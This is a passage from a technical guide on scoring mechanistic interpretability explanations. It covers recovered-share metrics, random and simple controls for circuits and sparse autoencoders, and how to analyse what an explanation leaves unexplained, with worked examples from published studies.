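The product would be exactly right if each scrub spoiled a random part of the heads' contribution, independently of the others, and nothing could be spoiled twice. It is not a general rule. In a follow-up from Redwood Research, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested a similar standard account on a model with the same design and the same two induction heads. They separately recovered 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and 53.3% for keys. The product is 17%, but the joint share was 28.2%. If all the failures had fallen on the same tokens, the joint share would have been 48.7%, the lowest separate share, so the failures seem to overlap in part.

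Like the shares, improvements to separate parts don't add up to the joint figure. In the 2022 experiment, moving from the standard account to average attention gained 25 points for queries and 7 each for keys and values, a total of 39, but the joint share rose by 27. A researcher therefore can't use separate tests to divide a joint improvement among the parts. The error is slight when all the remainders are small. For the hypothesis that left four heads intact, adding the separate remainders predicts a joint share of 92%, one point too high.

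### Equal percentages with different gaps

The follow-up paper used a different metric, based on path patching, which runs the model on one text but supplies a second text to every path that is unimportant under the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, so an increase on one token couldn't cancel a decrease on another. They called this average the unexplained effect. They then divided it by the effect of treating every path through the induction heads as unimportant, which directly gives the share that the hypothesis leaves unexplained.

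The joint share rose from 28.2% to 48.6%, 55.2% and finally 73.5% as they added paths. They call the last step "an increase of 18.3%", again meaning percentage points. Relative to the previous share, the increase is 33%, and it closed 41% of the remaining gap to 100%.

To find out what the 55.2% hypothesis was missing, they tested it on two subsets of the data, apparently with only head 1.5 patched. One subset contained predictions that induction helps with. The other contained tokens that had already appeared in the text, excluding the 200 most common.

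| | Full dataset | Induction subset | Repeats subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect (nats) | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Unexplained effect (nats) | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Share explained | 44% | 76% | 46% |

The hypothesis explains nearly the same share of the behaviour on the full dataset and the repeats subset, but the gap it leaves unexplained is more than three times as large on repeats. The full dataset and the induction subset have similar gaps, but their shares differ by 32 percentage points. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report worse performance on the repeats subset, but compared with the full dataset, only the gap is worse.

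The gap was the useful figure here because it suggested that the head was doing something besides induction. Head 1.5 also raises the predicted probability of any token that has already appeared, which the paper calls parroting. Adding the paths that parroting needs produced the rise to 73.5%.

Absolute gaps can also mislead, because they depend on how the researcher averages. The paper says that it uses the same induction subset as the 2022 experiment, but its total effect is 0.907 nats and the earlier denominator was 0.053. Averaging absolute changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling, which would explain part of the difference. But losses are never negative, so the average absolute change can't exceed the sum of the average losses before and after, which was 0.373 nats in the earlier experiment. Since 0.907 is above that limit, the two experiments probably averaged differently.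 For example, one may have counted excluded tokens as zeros. That would multiply every average loss by the same factor, so the shares would be unchanged but the gaps couldn't be compared.

Comparisons between models raise the same issue. An explanation that recovers 90% leaves 0.005 nats unrecovered if the denominator is 0.053 and 1.1 nats if it is 11. Neither number is enough to tell which explanation is better, because a nat may matter more in one model than in the other. Compute-equivalents are one attempt at a common scale.

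Another option is to choose a denominator with the same meaning in every model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies edits to a model's activations meant to change which answer it favours. It divides the average gain from each edit by the average gain from a much heavier intervention that copies in activations from the correct prompt after every remaining layer. If edits in two models both score 50%, each produces half the gain of this intervention in its own model, although the gains in log-probability may differ greatly. The paper also checks that the denominator stays positive in every bootstrap resample.

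That check is stricter than the one in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models that process images and text read values from bar charts. It calculates a share for each sample and reports that no denominator was smaller than 0.000001. This rules out division by zero, but not extreme shares from denominators slightly above that limit.

### Choosing which form to lead with

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar choice for decades. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, recommends reporting the result in each group and, for yes-or-no outcomes such as death, both an absolute and a relative effect. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that relative effects tend to vary less between populations with different levels of risk, but can exaggerate a treatment's importance when the outcome is rare. In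 one of its examples, 18.3% of patients on one stomach drug died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 17.5% on another. The risk ratio was 1.05 and the estimated difference was 0.93 percentage points.

Few trials follow this advice. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* reports that earlier reviews found only 8% to 20% of trials gave both relative and absolute effects, and that absolute effects were usually missing from the rest.

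The recommendation to report both carries over to interpretability, but the claim that relative effects are more stable may not. That claim is based on experience with treatments, and a revision that removes half of the remainder in one model might remove much less in another. If an interpretability paper reports the loss for the intact model, the lower reference, the old explanation and the new explanation, readers can calculate all four forms.

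A report should give the change in nats first when both explanations are of the same model and data and the reader wants to know whether the difference matters in practice. The change in nats is also the safest choice when either gap is close to zero.

Percentage points suit a claim that fixes the lower reference, such as one about what a pair of heads contributes. They work poorly when the lower reference is very bad, because large improvements then amount to fractions of a point. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that the lower reference can be this bad when a model is usually right and confident.

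The fraction of the remainder removed is the better measure in that situation, and whenever researchers agree about the upper reference but not the lower one. It also shows progress near the top of the scale more clearly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small continues phrases such as "The organization estimates that 50-" with a second number. Keeping two attention heads recovered 72.8% of the loss, and keeping eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%. The recovered share grew by only about a third, but the remainder fell by 93%.

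A paper should seldom lead with the ratio of shares, because choosing a convenient lower reference can make it almost arbitrarily large. Its one advantage is that it doesn't need an upper reference, so it can be useful for ordinary text when the target is the best achievable score and that score is unknown. The claim should then name the lower reference, as in "the new explanation improves on word-pair statistics by twice as much as the old one".

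## Testing against random and simple alternatives

A high recovered share is weak evidence for an explanation if an arbitrary explanation of the same size recovers nearly as much. McDougall and colleagues' copy-suppression result has this problem. They recovered 76.9% of the effect of head L10H7, but the same kind of ablation recovered more than 50% for many other late heads.

To correct for this, the researcher needs a control, an alternative that lacks whatever the claim credits the explanation with. For a circuit, it could be a set of randomly chosen connections. If the explanation recovers a share R and the control recovers Rc, then

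control-adjusted share = (R − Rc) / (1 − Rc).

The adjusted share is the fraction of the behaviour missed by the control that the explanation recovers. If the control typically recovered 50% for late heads, the adjusted share for L10H7 would be 26.9/50, or 54%.

Let C be the control's score, with E, L and U as before. Then

R − Rc = (E − C) / (U − L) and 1 − Rc = (U − C) / (U − L).

Dividing the first by the second cancels U − L and leaves (E − C) / (U − C), which is the ordinary recovered share with the control's score as the lower reference. The result doesn't depend on the original lower reference, L, provided that changing L wouldn't change E or C. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, has the same form.

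The table uses the running example, where the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, the explanation 3 and the ablated model 13.

| Control's loss (nats) | Control's share | Explanation's share | Control-adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9% | 91% | 90% |
| 4 | 82% | 91% | 50% |
| 3.2 | 89% | 91% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 91% | −100% |

As with a rival explanation, the adjusted share becomes unstable when the control recovers much of the behaviour, so the researcher should report both the adjusted share and the control's own share.

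A random control needs many draws. Averaging their scores before dividing is safest, because one draw that scores close to 100% can dominate an average of adjusted shares. The researcher should also count how many draws the explanation beats. If 100 random circuits recovered between 88% and 90%, a circuit that recovered 91% would beat them all, but its adjusted share would be only about 18%. The count makes luck an unlikely reason for the difference, and the adjusted share measures its size.

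### What the control has to match

A control should have every advantage the explanation has, except the one the claim is about. The most obvious advantage is size, so a random circuit should have as many connections as the proposed one, and a random set of directions should have as many dimensions as the proposed set. A control for an SAE should have the same number of features and the same number active per token.

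The scoring procedure can undo this matching. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected connections, while source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level scoring gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level scoring.

Source-level scoring would help a random control even more. The circuit used to set the discovery threshold for Pythia-1.4B keeps 2.6% of the model's 80,581 connections. Most components have dozens or hundreds of outgoing connections, so a random 2.6% would include at least one from nearly every component. Source-level scoring would then restore about 98% of the connections, making the random control almost identical to the intact model.

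With edge-level scoring, a random control can instead be too weak, because connections drawn one at a time may not form any complete path from the input to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes this as a risk even for a real discovery method, attribution with integrated gradients, which ranks connections independently. In models larger than Pythia-160M, circuits found with this method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size found by removing connections one at a time recovered 79% to 99%.

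Fitting an explanation to data also gives it an advantage over a control that wasn't fitted. The researcher should therefore fit the control to the same data in the same way, and test both on new data.

A researcher who tunes a circuit by trying 100 candidates and keeping the best should compare it with the best of 100 random circuits. Suppose the shares recovered by random circuits follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 100 would then recover about 45% on average. Compared with the average random circuit, a share of 45% gives an adjusted share of 31%, although the best of 100 random circuits would typically do as well. Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the advantage of trying many circuits, because a circuit that recovers a large share by luck still does so on new prompts.

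### Published circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Two belong to models that Tracr compiled from short programs. The other four come from trained transformers. Those for the name task and for comparing years are in GPT-2 small, and those for induction and Python documentation are in smaller models.

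Their main test compares each of these four circuits with 100 random ones. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output to an empty circuit until it reaches a chosen size, which avoids disconnected edges. They then measure the average squared difference between each circuit's score and the full model's. A circuit passes if a test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that it beats fewer than 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96.

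The induction and documentation circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's connections. The circuits for names and years outperformed even random circuits with 90% of the connections. This is good evidence that the published circuits are not arbitrary subsets of the model.

A random circuit containing 90% of a model is a weaker baseline than its size suggests, because it can easily omit connections that a behaviour needs. If a behaviour depends on 50 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 90%, it includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict that, if only the proposed circuit does the task, a random circuit should be as faithful as the proposed one about as often as it contains the proposed one. Their results roughly followed this pattern, more closely for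 the induction circuit than for the documentation circuit.

A circuit that beats random circuits may still contain unnecessary connections. To test for these, Shi and colleagues added a random path to each circuit, removed one of the new connections and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to estimate the effect of removing a presumably irrelevant connection. By this standard, the circuits for names and years both contained unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about 20% of the names circuit and 50% of the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

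Shi and colleagues also compared the damage from removing each circuit with the damage from removing random connections. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing an equal number of connections from the rest of the model. When the random connections could come from anywhere in the model, the documentation circuit no longer passed. For names and years, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone when activations were replaced with those from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

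Random circuits can also expose weak discovery methods. Mueller and colleagues built random circuits by giving every connection a random importance score. On the name task, circuits found by information flow routes were further from the model's behaviour than the random circuits in both Gemma-2 2B (0.75 against 0.69) and Llama-3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.74).

A circuit that the same method finds on different inputs is a harder control than a random circuit, because it has been through the same search. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses such circuits to test whether models copy rare and common words in different ways. The model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided tokens into four frequency bands and added a condition that mixed them. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

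Circuits for rarer tokens were larger and used different connections, but the comparison undermines the claim that each circuit is specialised for its own frequency band. The connections specific to one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These results do not cast doubt on the circuits' ability to copy tokens.

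The researchers also checked that their tests could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed in six of them that the rules used different components. In those six, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The main test could still have missed differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

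### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A random control for an SAE can randomise either the SAE or the model it describes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B alongside three controls with the same starting weights, data and settings:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the features' directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder still learns when to use them.
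- In the *frozen encoder*, the random starting weights determine which inputs activate each feature, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

The table shows the variance explained by one SAE design with 160 active features per token. Variance explained is a recovered share, so the adjustment applies directly.

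| Version | Variance explained | Trained SAE's share after adjusting for this control |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 29% |
| Frozen encoder | 60% | 63% |
| Frozen decoder | 58% | 64% |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random controls match trained SAEs. On this measure, only the soft-frozen version comes close, and it is not very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction orthogonal to that starting value, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal, and its success shows mainly that training doesn't have to move the directions far.

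The fully frozen controls are more informative. One test measured whether a single feature could identify a topic, sentiment or language. A trained SAE and one with a frozen decoder both scored 70%, and one with a frozen encoder scored 65%. Guessing would score 50%. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and the test chose the best one for each concept, so some features would do well by chance, as in the tuning problem with its 100 candidates.

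The results for editing facts in the model were mixed. In this test, researchers change SAE features to make the model answer, for example, that Paris is in Japan, while still answering that Parisians speak French. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 in most settings, the frozen decoder 0.57 to 0.62, and the soft-frozen decoder as much as 0.78. A language model's descriptions of the features predicted when a feature was active with 90% accuracy for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one, but only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 70%.

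These comparisons are evidence that learning the directions improves reconstruction. They also undermine the claim that if a single feature predicts a concept, the SAE has found one of the model's own concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding most of the directions that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%.

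### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Randomising the model instead tests whether a score reflects something the model learned. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of tests for SAEs. A March 2025 update compared SAEs trained on the finished Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised version, and those for the finished model generally scored much higher. If the scores had been similar, they could have come from patterns in the text or from the SAE's training alone.

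The exception was a test that uses simple classifiers to detect topics from the model's activations. It removes the SAE features most relevant to one topic and checks whether that topic's classifier loses more accuracy than the others. The classifiers were already much less accurate on the untrained model, so losses of accuracy there aren't directly comparable with those on the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their tests are for comparing SAEs on the same model.

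Loss recovered would be especially hard to compare between trained and untrained models. An untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary whether or not its activations are intact. Zeroing the activations should therefore barely change the loss, which leaves a denominator close to zero. A low or erratic score for the untrained model would then be weak evidence about the SAE.

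### SAE features against neurons

Neurons are a simpler alternative to SAE features because they need no further training. Mueller and colleagues compared the two in the second track of their benchmark, which tests how well a method locates a known variable inside a model. They define a neuron as a single dimension of an activation.

One such variable is the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. The researchers run the model on this sum, but set the features thought to hold the carried digit to their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If these are the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

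Three methods train a mask to select the relevant neurons, SAE features or principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. A fourth method learns new directions using the known variable as a guide. The table gives scores averaged over layers for the carried digit and for the position and letter of the correct choice in multiple-choice science questions.

| Features | Letter, Gemma-2 | Position, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Carried digit, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
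|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| SAE features | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 | 32 | 38 |
| Directions learned for the variable | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 | 31 | 54 |

SAE features did worse than neurons in five columns and about the same in the sixth. For the letter in Gemma-2, the SAE features' control-adjusted share is (70 − 82) / (100 − 82), or −67%. Averaging over layers doesn't fully explain the gap, because neurons also did better at the best layer for both multiple-choice variables.

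The directions learned for the variable usually did best, but they had an advantage because the researchers trained them to represent that variable, whereas the SAEs were public ones trained without reference to it. The comparison between SAEs and neurons is fairer, since both relied on a mask to connect existing features to the variable. This comparison counts against the claim that SAEs make known variables easier to locate. It doesn't test whether people find SAE features easier to understand than neurons, or whether SAEs can reveal variables nobody had thought to look for.

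### Named directions against principal components

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report a case where a control far outperformed the explanation. They studied how Pythia-1B chooses the closing bracket in strings with four types of bracket. In their account, the model tracks the open brackets in a stack, reads the type of the most recent one and produces the matching closer.

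Four named groups of directions in the model's activations represent the current token, the contents of the stack, the position in the string and the answer. The test of whether these directions are enough removed everything else from the outputs of 10 MLPs and 14 attention heads. It also replaced the outputs of the eight first-layer heads with averages for each position, and let the rest of the model run normally.

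The score was the logit difference between the correct closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one, divided by the same difference in the intact model. A score of zero means no preference between the two brackets. The researchers fitted the directions on 256 strings and tested them on 384 others. The last two columns of the table give the control-adjusted share, one column for each control.

| What the outputs retain | Share of the contrast kept | Adjusted for principal components | Adjusted for the linear surrogate |
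|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow set of named directions (38) | 44.9% | −468% | 38% |
| Broad set of named directions (70 to 190) | 76.3% | −144% | 73% |
| Broad set plus 64 principal components | 91.9% | 16% | 91% |
| Principal components (128 per MLP, 64 per head) | 90.3% | 0% | 89% |
| A "linear surrogate" | 11.0% | −818% | 0% |

A paper that reported only the linear surrogate could present the broad set as recovering 73% of what a simple alternative missed. But the same set does much worse than principal components when they are the control. As with any lower reference, the researcher should choose the control before seeing the results.

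Size explains only part of the difference. The narrow set has far fewer directions than the principal-component control, but the broad set has more than the control in every attention head and possibly in some of the MLPs. The broad set still does worse because principal components are calculated from the activations to keep as much of the variation as possible, while a named direction also has to correspond to a variable in the algorithm.

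Principal components compress the activations, and they can preserve the model's behaviour without anyone knowing what they represent. Their 90.3% score shows that a modest number of directions is enough for most of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain how the model matches brackets.

The broad set of named directions keeps 76.3% of the contrast, but unnamed directions did better, so the score alone doesn't show that the names matter. The named directions also miss something that the task uses, because adding 64 principal components to the broad set recovered another 15.6 points.

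Evidence for the names comes from a different test. Ji and colleagues removed named directions, kept everything else, and compared the result with those for five random sets of equally many directions.

| Directions removed | Share of the contrast kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 61.4% |
| Stack, from five MLPs and three heads | 37.2% | 14.8% |
| Random, from the same components | 96.8% to 101.5% | 58.4% to 62.6% |
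| Answer, from four MLPs and 11 heads | 48.1% | 39.3% |
| Random, from the same components | 99.5% to 100.4% | 60.4% to 61.8% |

The claim that the model depends on the stack and answer directions easily survives this comparison, but the control is weak. There are 24 stack directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, and a random set of 24 contains on average only about 1% of an activation's squared length. Removing the 24 largest principal components would be a harder test because it would remove much more of the activation. However, the fitted stack representation accounts for only 8% to 13% of the variance in the residual stream at the measured layers, so its size alone doesn't explain its importance.

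### False explanations as controls

A false explanation can be a poor control for a true one because it can itself make predictions worse. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much explanations help a language model forecast the results of experiments. In one test, the model had to predict how much adding squared terms would change another model's accuracy on 40 tasks. The researchers wrote a true note about whether each task was linear or nonlinear, which largely determines whether squared terms help, and a false note that gave the wrong form.

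| Information given to the forecaster | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Description and true note | 3.8 |
| Description only | 6.4 |
| Description and false note | 8.2 |

The true note reduced the error by 2.6 points compared with no note and by 4.4 points compared with the false one. The second figure is larger because the false note itself raised the error by 1.8 points. If zero error counts as 100% recovery, the true note recovers 41% measured from the error with no note and 53% measured from the error with the false note.

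The 2.6 points measure what the true note contributed. Because the 4.4 points measure the difference between giving the forecaster a true note and a false one, they would overstate the value of an explanation to someone who would otherwise have had none. Resample ablation can inflate a circuit's score in the same way, because it gives the lower reference false information instead of none. The 2.6-point gain came from a strong clue that the researchers wrote for the experiment. When Ning and colleagues used notes that AI agents had written about planned experiments, they could not confirm that the notes improved the forecasts.

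## Examining what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can beat every control and still leave part of the behaviour unrecovered. In the running example, the gap is 1 nat. This gap could come from a mechanism the researcher overlooked, measurement noise, or damage caused by the ablation itself. The explanation may also be worse than the gap suggests, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average.

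### Separating the sources

| Source | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat the measurement with new prompts and new random replacements | The gap changes size or sign, or moves to different tokens |
| Missing mechanism | Restore small groups of omitted components | The gap shrinks, and does so again on new data |
| Damage from the intervention | Replace the omitted parts with several different constants | The gap depends on the constant |
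| Opposing errors | Average the increases and decreases in loss separately | Both are large compared with the difference between them |

Suppose the gap averages 0.005 nats and varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error is also 0.005 nats, so the gap might be noise. With a million tokens, the standard error falls to 0.0005 nats and the gap is clearly real. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the researcher should resample whole documents.

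A researcher has to restore components in groups to find a missing mechanism, because a single component may have no effect without its partners. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares these combinations to logic gates. Two components form an OR gate if either can produce the behaviour alone. Corrupting one of them in a normal run then changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. An AND gate needs both components, so corrupting one removes the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. In an ADDER gate the effects add up, and both tests detect each component. The paper combines the two interventions so that the circuit includes all three types of gate.

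Restoring enough components always closes the gap between the behaviour the explanation recovers and the full model's behaviour. Closing part of the gap by restoring a group of components is therefore good evidence of a missing mechanism only if restoring random groups of the same size closes less of it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had stronger evidence for parroting because they identified it before restoring its paths.

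The researcher can detect damage from the intervention by comparing different constants, because all constants remove the same information about the input. If replacing the omitted components with zeros gives a gap of 1 nat and replacing them with better constants gives a gap of 0.4 nats, at least 0.6 nats of the first gap come from the choice of zeros.

The researcher can detect opposing errors by comparing the losses token by token. Suppose the increases add 0.35 nats to the average and the decreases subtract 0.25. The net gap is 0.10 nats, but the average absolute change is 0.60. Noise also inflates the absolute change, because positive and negative noise can't cancel once the signs are removed. To gauge the noise, the researcher can run the same explanation twice with different random replacements and average the absolute differences in loss between the runs. If that average is 0.55 nats,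 most of the 0.60 may be noise.

### A rare behaviour in an average

Even when the whole remainder comes from one missing mechanism, it can be too small to attract attention. If omitting a mechanism costs g nats on a fraction p of tokens and nothing on the rest, then

remainder = pg / (L − U).

Suppose leaving out a mechanism raises the loss by 5 nats on 0.1% of tokens. The average gap is 0.001 × 5, or 0.005 nats, which is 0.045% of an 11-nat denominator. An explanation without the mechanism could still recover more than 99.95% of the model's performance. On the affected tokens, however, an extra 5 nats divides the probability of the correct token by 148, so a probability of 90% would fall to 0.6%.

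| Tokens affected | Average gap (nats) | Remainder, 11-nat denominator | Remainder, 1.5-nat denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.45% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.045% | 0.33% |
| 0.01% | 0.0005 | 0.0045% | 0.033% |

A better lower reference helps less here than in earlier examples. Reducing the denominator from 11 nats to 1.5 makes the remainder seven times larger, but at 0.33% it still looks negligible. Restricting the inputs to the affected tokens helps much more, because the gap there is 5 nats, a thousand times the average over all tokens.

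Rare tokens can matter more than their frequency suggests, because they might be the ones that determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that a model trained for good average performance may still have a meaningful probability of rare, very harmful behaviour. A recovered share based on average loss can likewise be high even when the explanation fails on these rare tokens.

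The researcher also has to test enough text to find the behaviour. If it affects 0.1% of tokens, a sample of 1,000 independent tokens has a 37% chance of containing no affected tokens, and a sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. More generally, if a researcher sees no failures in n tokens, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely tokens). Such a circuit could match the model on likely tokens and still misrepresent an unlikely but dangerous one.

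### Subgroups, worst cases and coverage

If the researcher can guess where an explanation might fail, the simplest check is to calculate the gap separately for each kind of input. The average gap is the mean of the groups' gaps, weighted by each group's share of the tokens. In this invented example, the explanation recovers 99% overall, and every group has an 11-nat denominator.

| Text | Share of tokens | Gap (nats) | Contribution to the average gap (nats) | Share recovered |
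|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 90% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 99.5% |
| Computer code | 9% | 0.50 | 0.045 | 95.5% |
| Tables of numbers | 1% | 2.00 | 0.020 | 82% |
| All text | 100% | 0.11 | 0.110 | 99% |

Code and tables make up a tenth of the tokens but produce 59% of the gap. In real data the denominators would also differ between groups, so each group's gap in nats should be reported alongside its share.

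The researcher should choose some groups in advance, based on the claim. An explanation of how a model handles names, for example, should be tested on common and rare names. Sorting the tokens by their gaps can also show what the worst ones have in common, but any pattern found this way needs checking on new text, because among 100 groups with no real differences, about five would look significantly worse than average at the 5% level.

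Worst cases, which Miller and colleagues recommend reporting, are harder to summarise. The largest gap in a test tends to grow with the number of tokens, so maximums from studies with different amounts of data aren't comparable. A percentile avoids this but can miss large gaps on a few tokens. If 0.1% of tokens have a gap of 5 nats and the rest have none, the 99th percentile is zero, while the average over the worst 1% of tokens is 0.5 nats and over the worst 0.1% is 5 nats. The average over a stated fraction of tokens with the largest gaps is more informative than a maximum or a percentile.

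Coverage is the proportion of inputs on which the explanation meets a stated standard, such as a gap below 0.1 nats. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report such a figure in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic. They replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. Coverage on ordinary text would probably be higher, so anyone quoting the figure should also say how the prompts were chosen.

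### What sparse autoencoders miss

SAE errors are the most closely studied remainder in interpretability. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee's 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, found that they do about 2 to 4.5 times as much damage as random changes of the same size, which is probably an overestimate.

The random points came from isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a model may be insensitive to changes along those it hardly uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic noise. For one baseline, they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two other real activations. For another, they used the difference between two artificial activations, sampled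 to match the mean and covariance of real ones.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for isotropic noise, but most of the difference disappeared with realistic noise. At layer 6, SAE reconstructions and the realistic noise caused nearly the same KL divergence. The match was less consistent at other layers, and they say this variation remains unexplained.

The baseline in Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier *Interim research report* had a different flaw. It moved each activation towards another activation, which also partly subtracts the original one. Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction does extra damage. The report now carries a note that its author is less confident in the result. As with lower references, the choice of comparison determined whether errors of the same size looked unusually harmful or normal.

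The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. The errors still do about as much damage as realistic changes to the activation, so they probably contain information that the model uses.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied what that information might be. They fitted a linear function to predict the SAE's error from the original activation. The part it can predict is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, fitting each function on 150,000 activations and testing it on 97,000 others.

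Depending on the SAE, the function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The size of the error was easier to predict, with an R-squared between 70% and 95% for most SAEs. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same contexts as smaller ones, so the errors were not just chance results of training a particular SAE. A researcher could use a small SAE to find text that a larger one will probably handle badly.

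The two parts respond differently to scale. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as SAEs grew wider, provided the number of active features didn't change. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the curve

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of features. This gives 31% at 16,000 features and 22% at a million. With unlimited features, the curve levels off at 18.6%, of which 12.2 points would be nonlinear error. These limits assume that the trend continues far beyond the SAEs tested, and in some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly with width.

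To test whether each part of the error affects the model's performance, the researchers inserted the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. They set 0% at the loss with the reconstruction alone and 100% at the intact model's loss, so the score was the share of the loss gap left by the reconstruction that each part closed. Both parts closed the gap roughly in proportion to their size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore does affect the model's performance.

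The nonlinear part of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error is harder to explain than the linear part. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* describes training a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAE outputs from earlier components predicted 6% to 10% of the total error.

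An earlier study, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, lists several possible reasons for imperfect reconstructions: researchers might be training SAEs badly or allowing too few active features, part of the signal might be too dense for a sparse method, or the assumptions behind SAEs might be wrong. The persistent nonlinear error makes it less likely that more features alone would fix the problem, but it doesn't show which of the other reasons is right.

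### Errors as nodes in a graph

*Circuit Tracing* includes the cross-layer transcoder's errors in the explanation. For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the transcoder and add back the exact difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, however much that output depends on the corrections, so its recovered share would be 100% even if the transcoder were useless.

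The researchers draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors, and its edges show how strongly each node directly affects another. An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from. The scores come from these steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, so that opposing effects can't cancel, and rescale each node's inputs to add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
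2. Multiply the edges along each path and add up the paths between every pair of nodes. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
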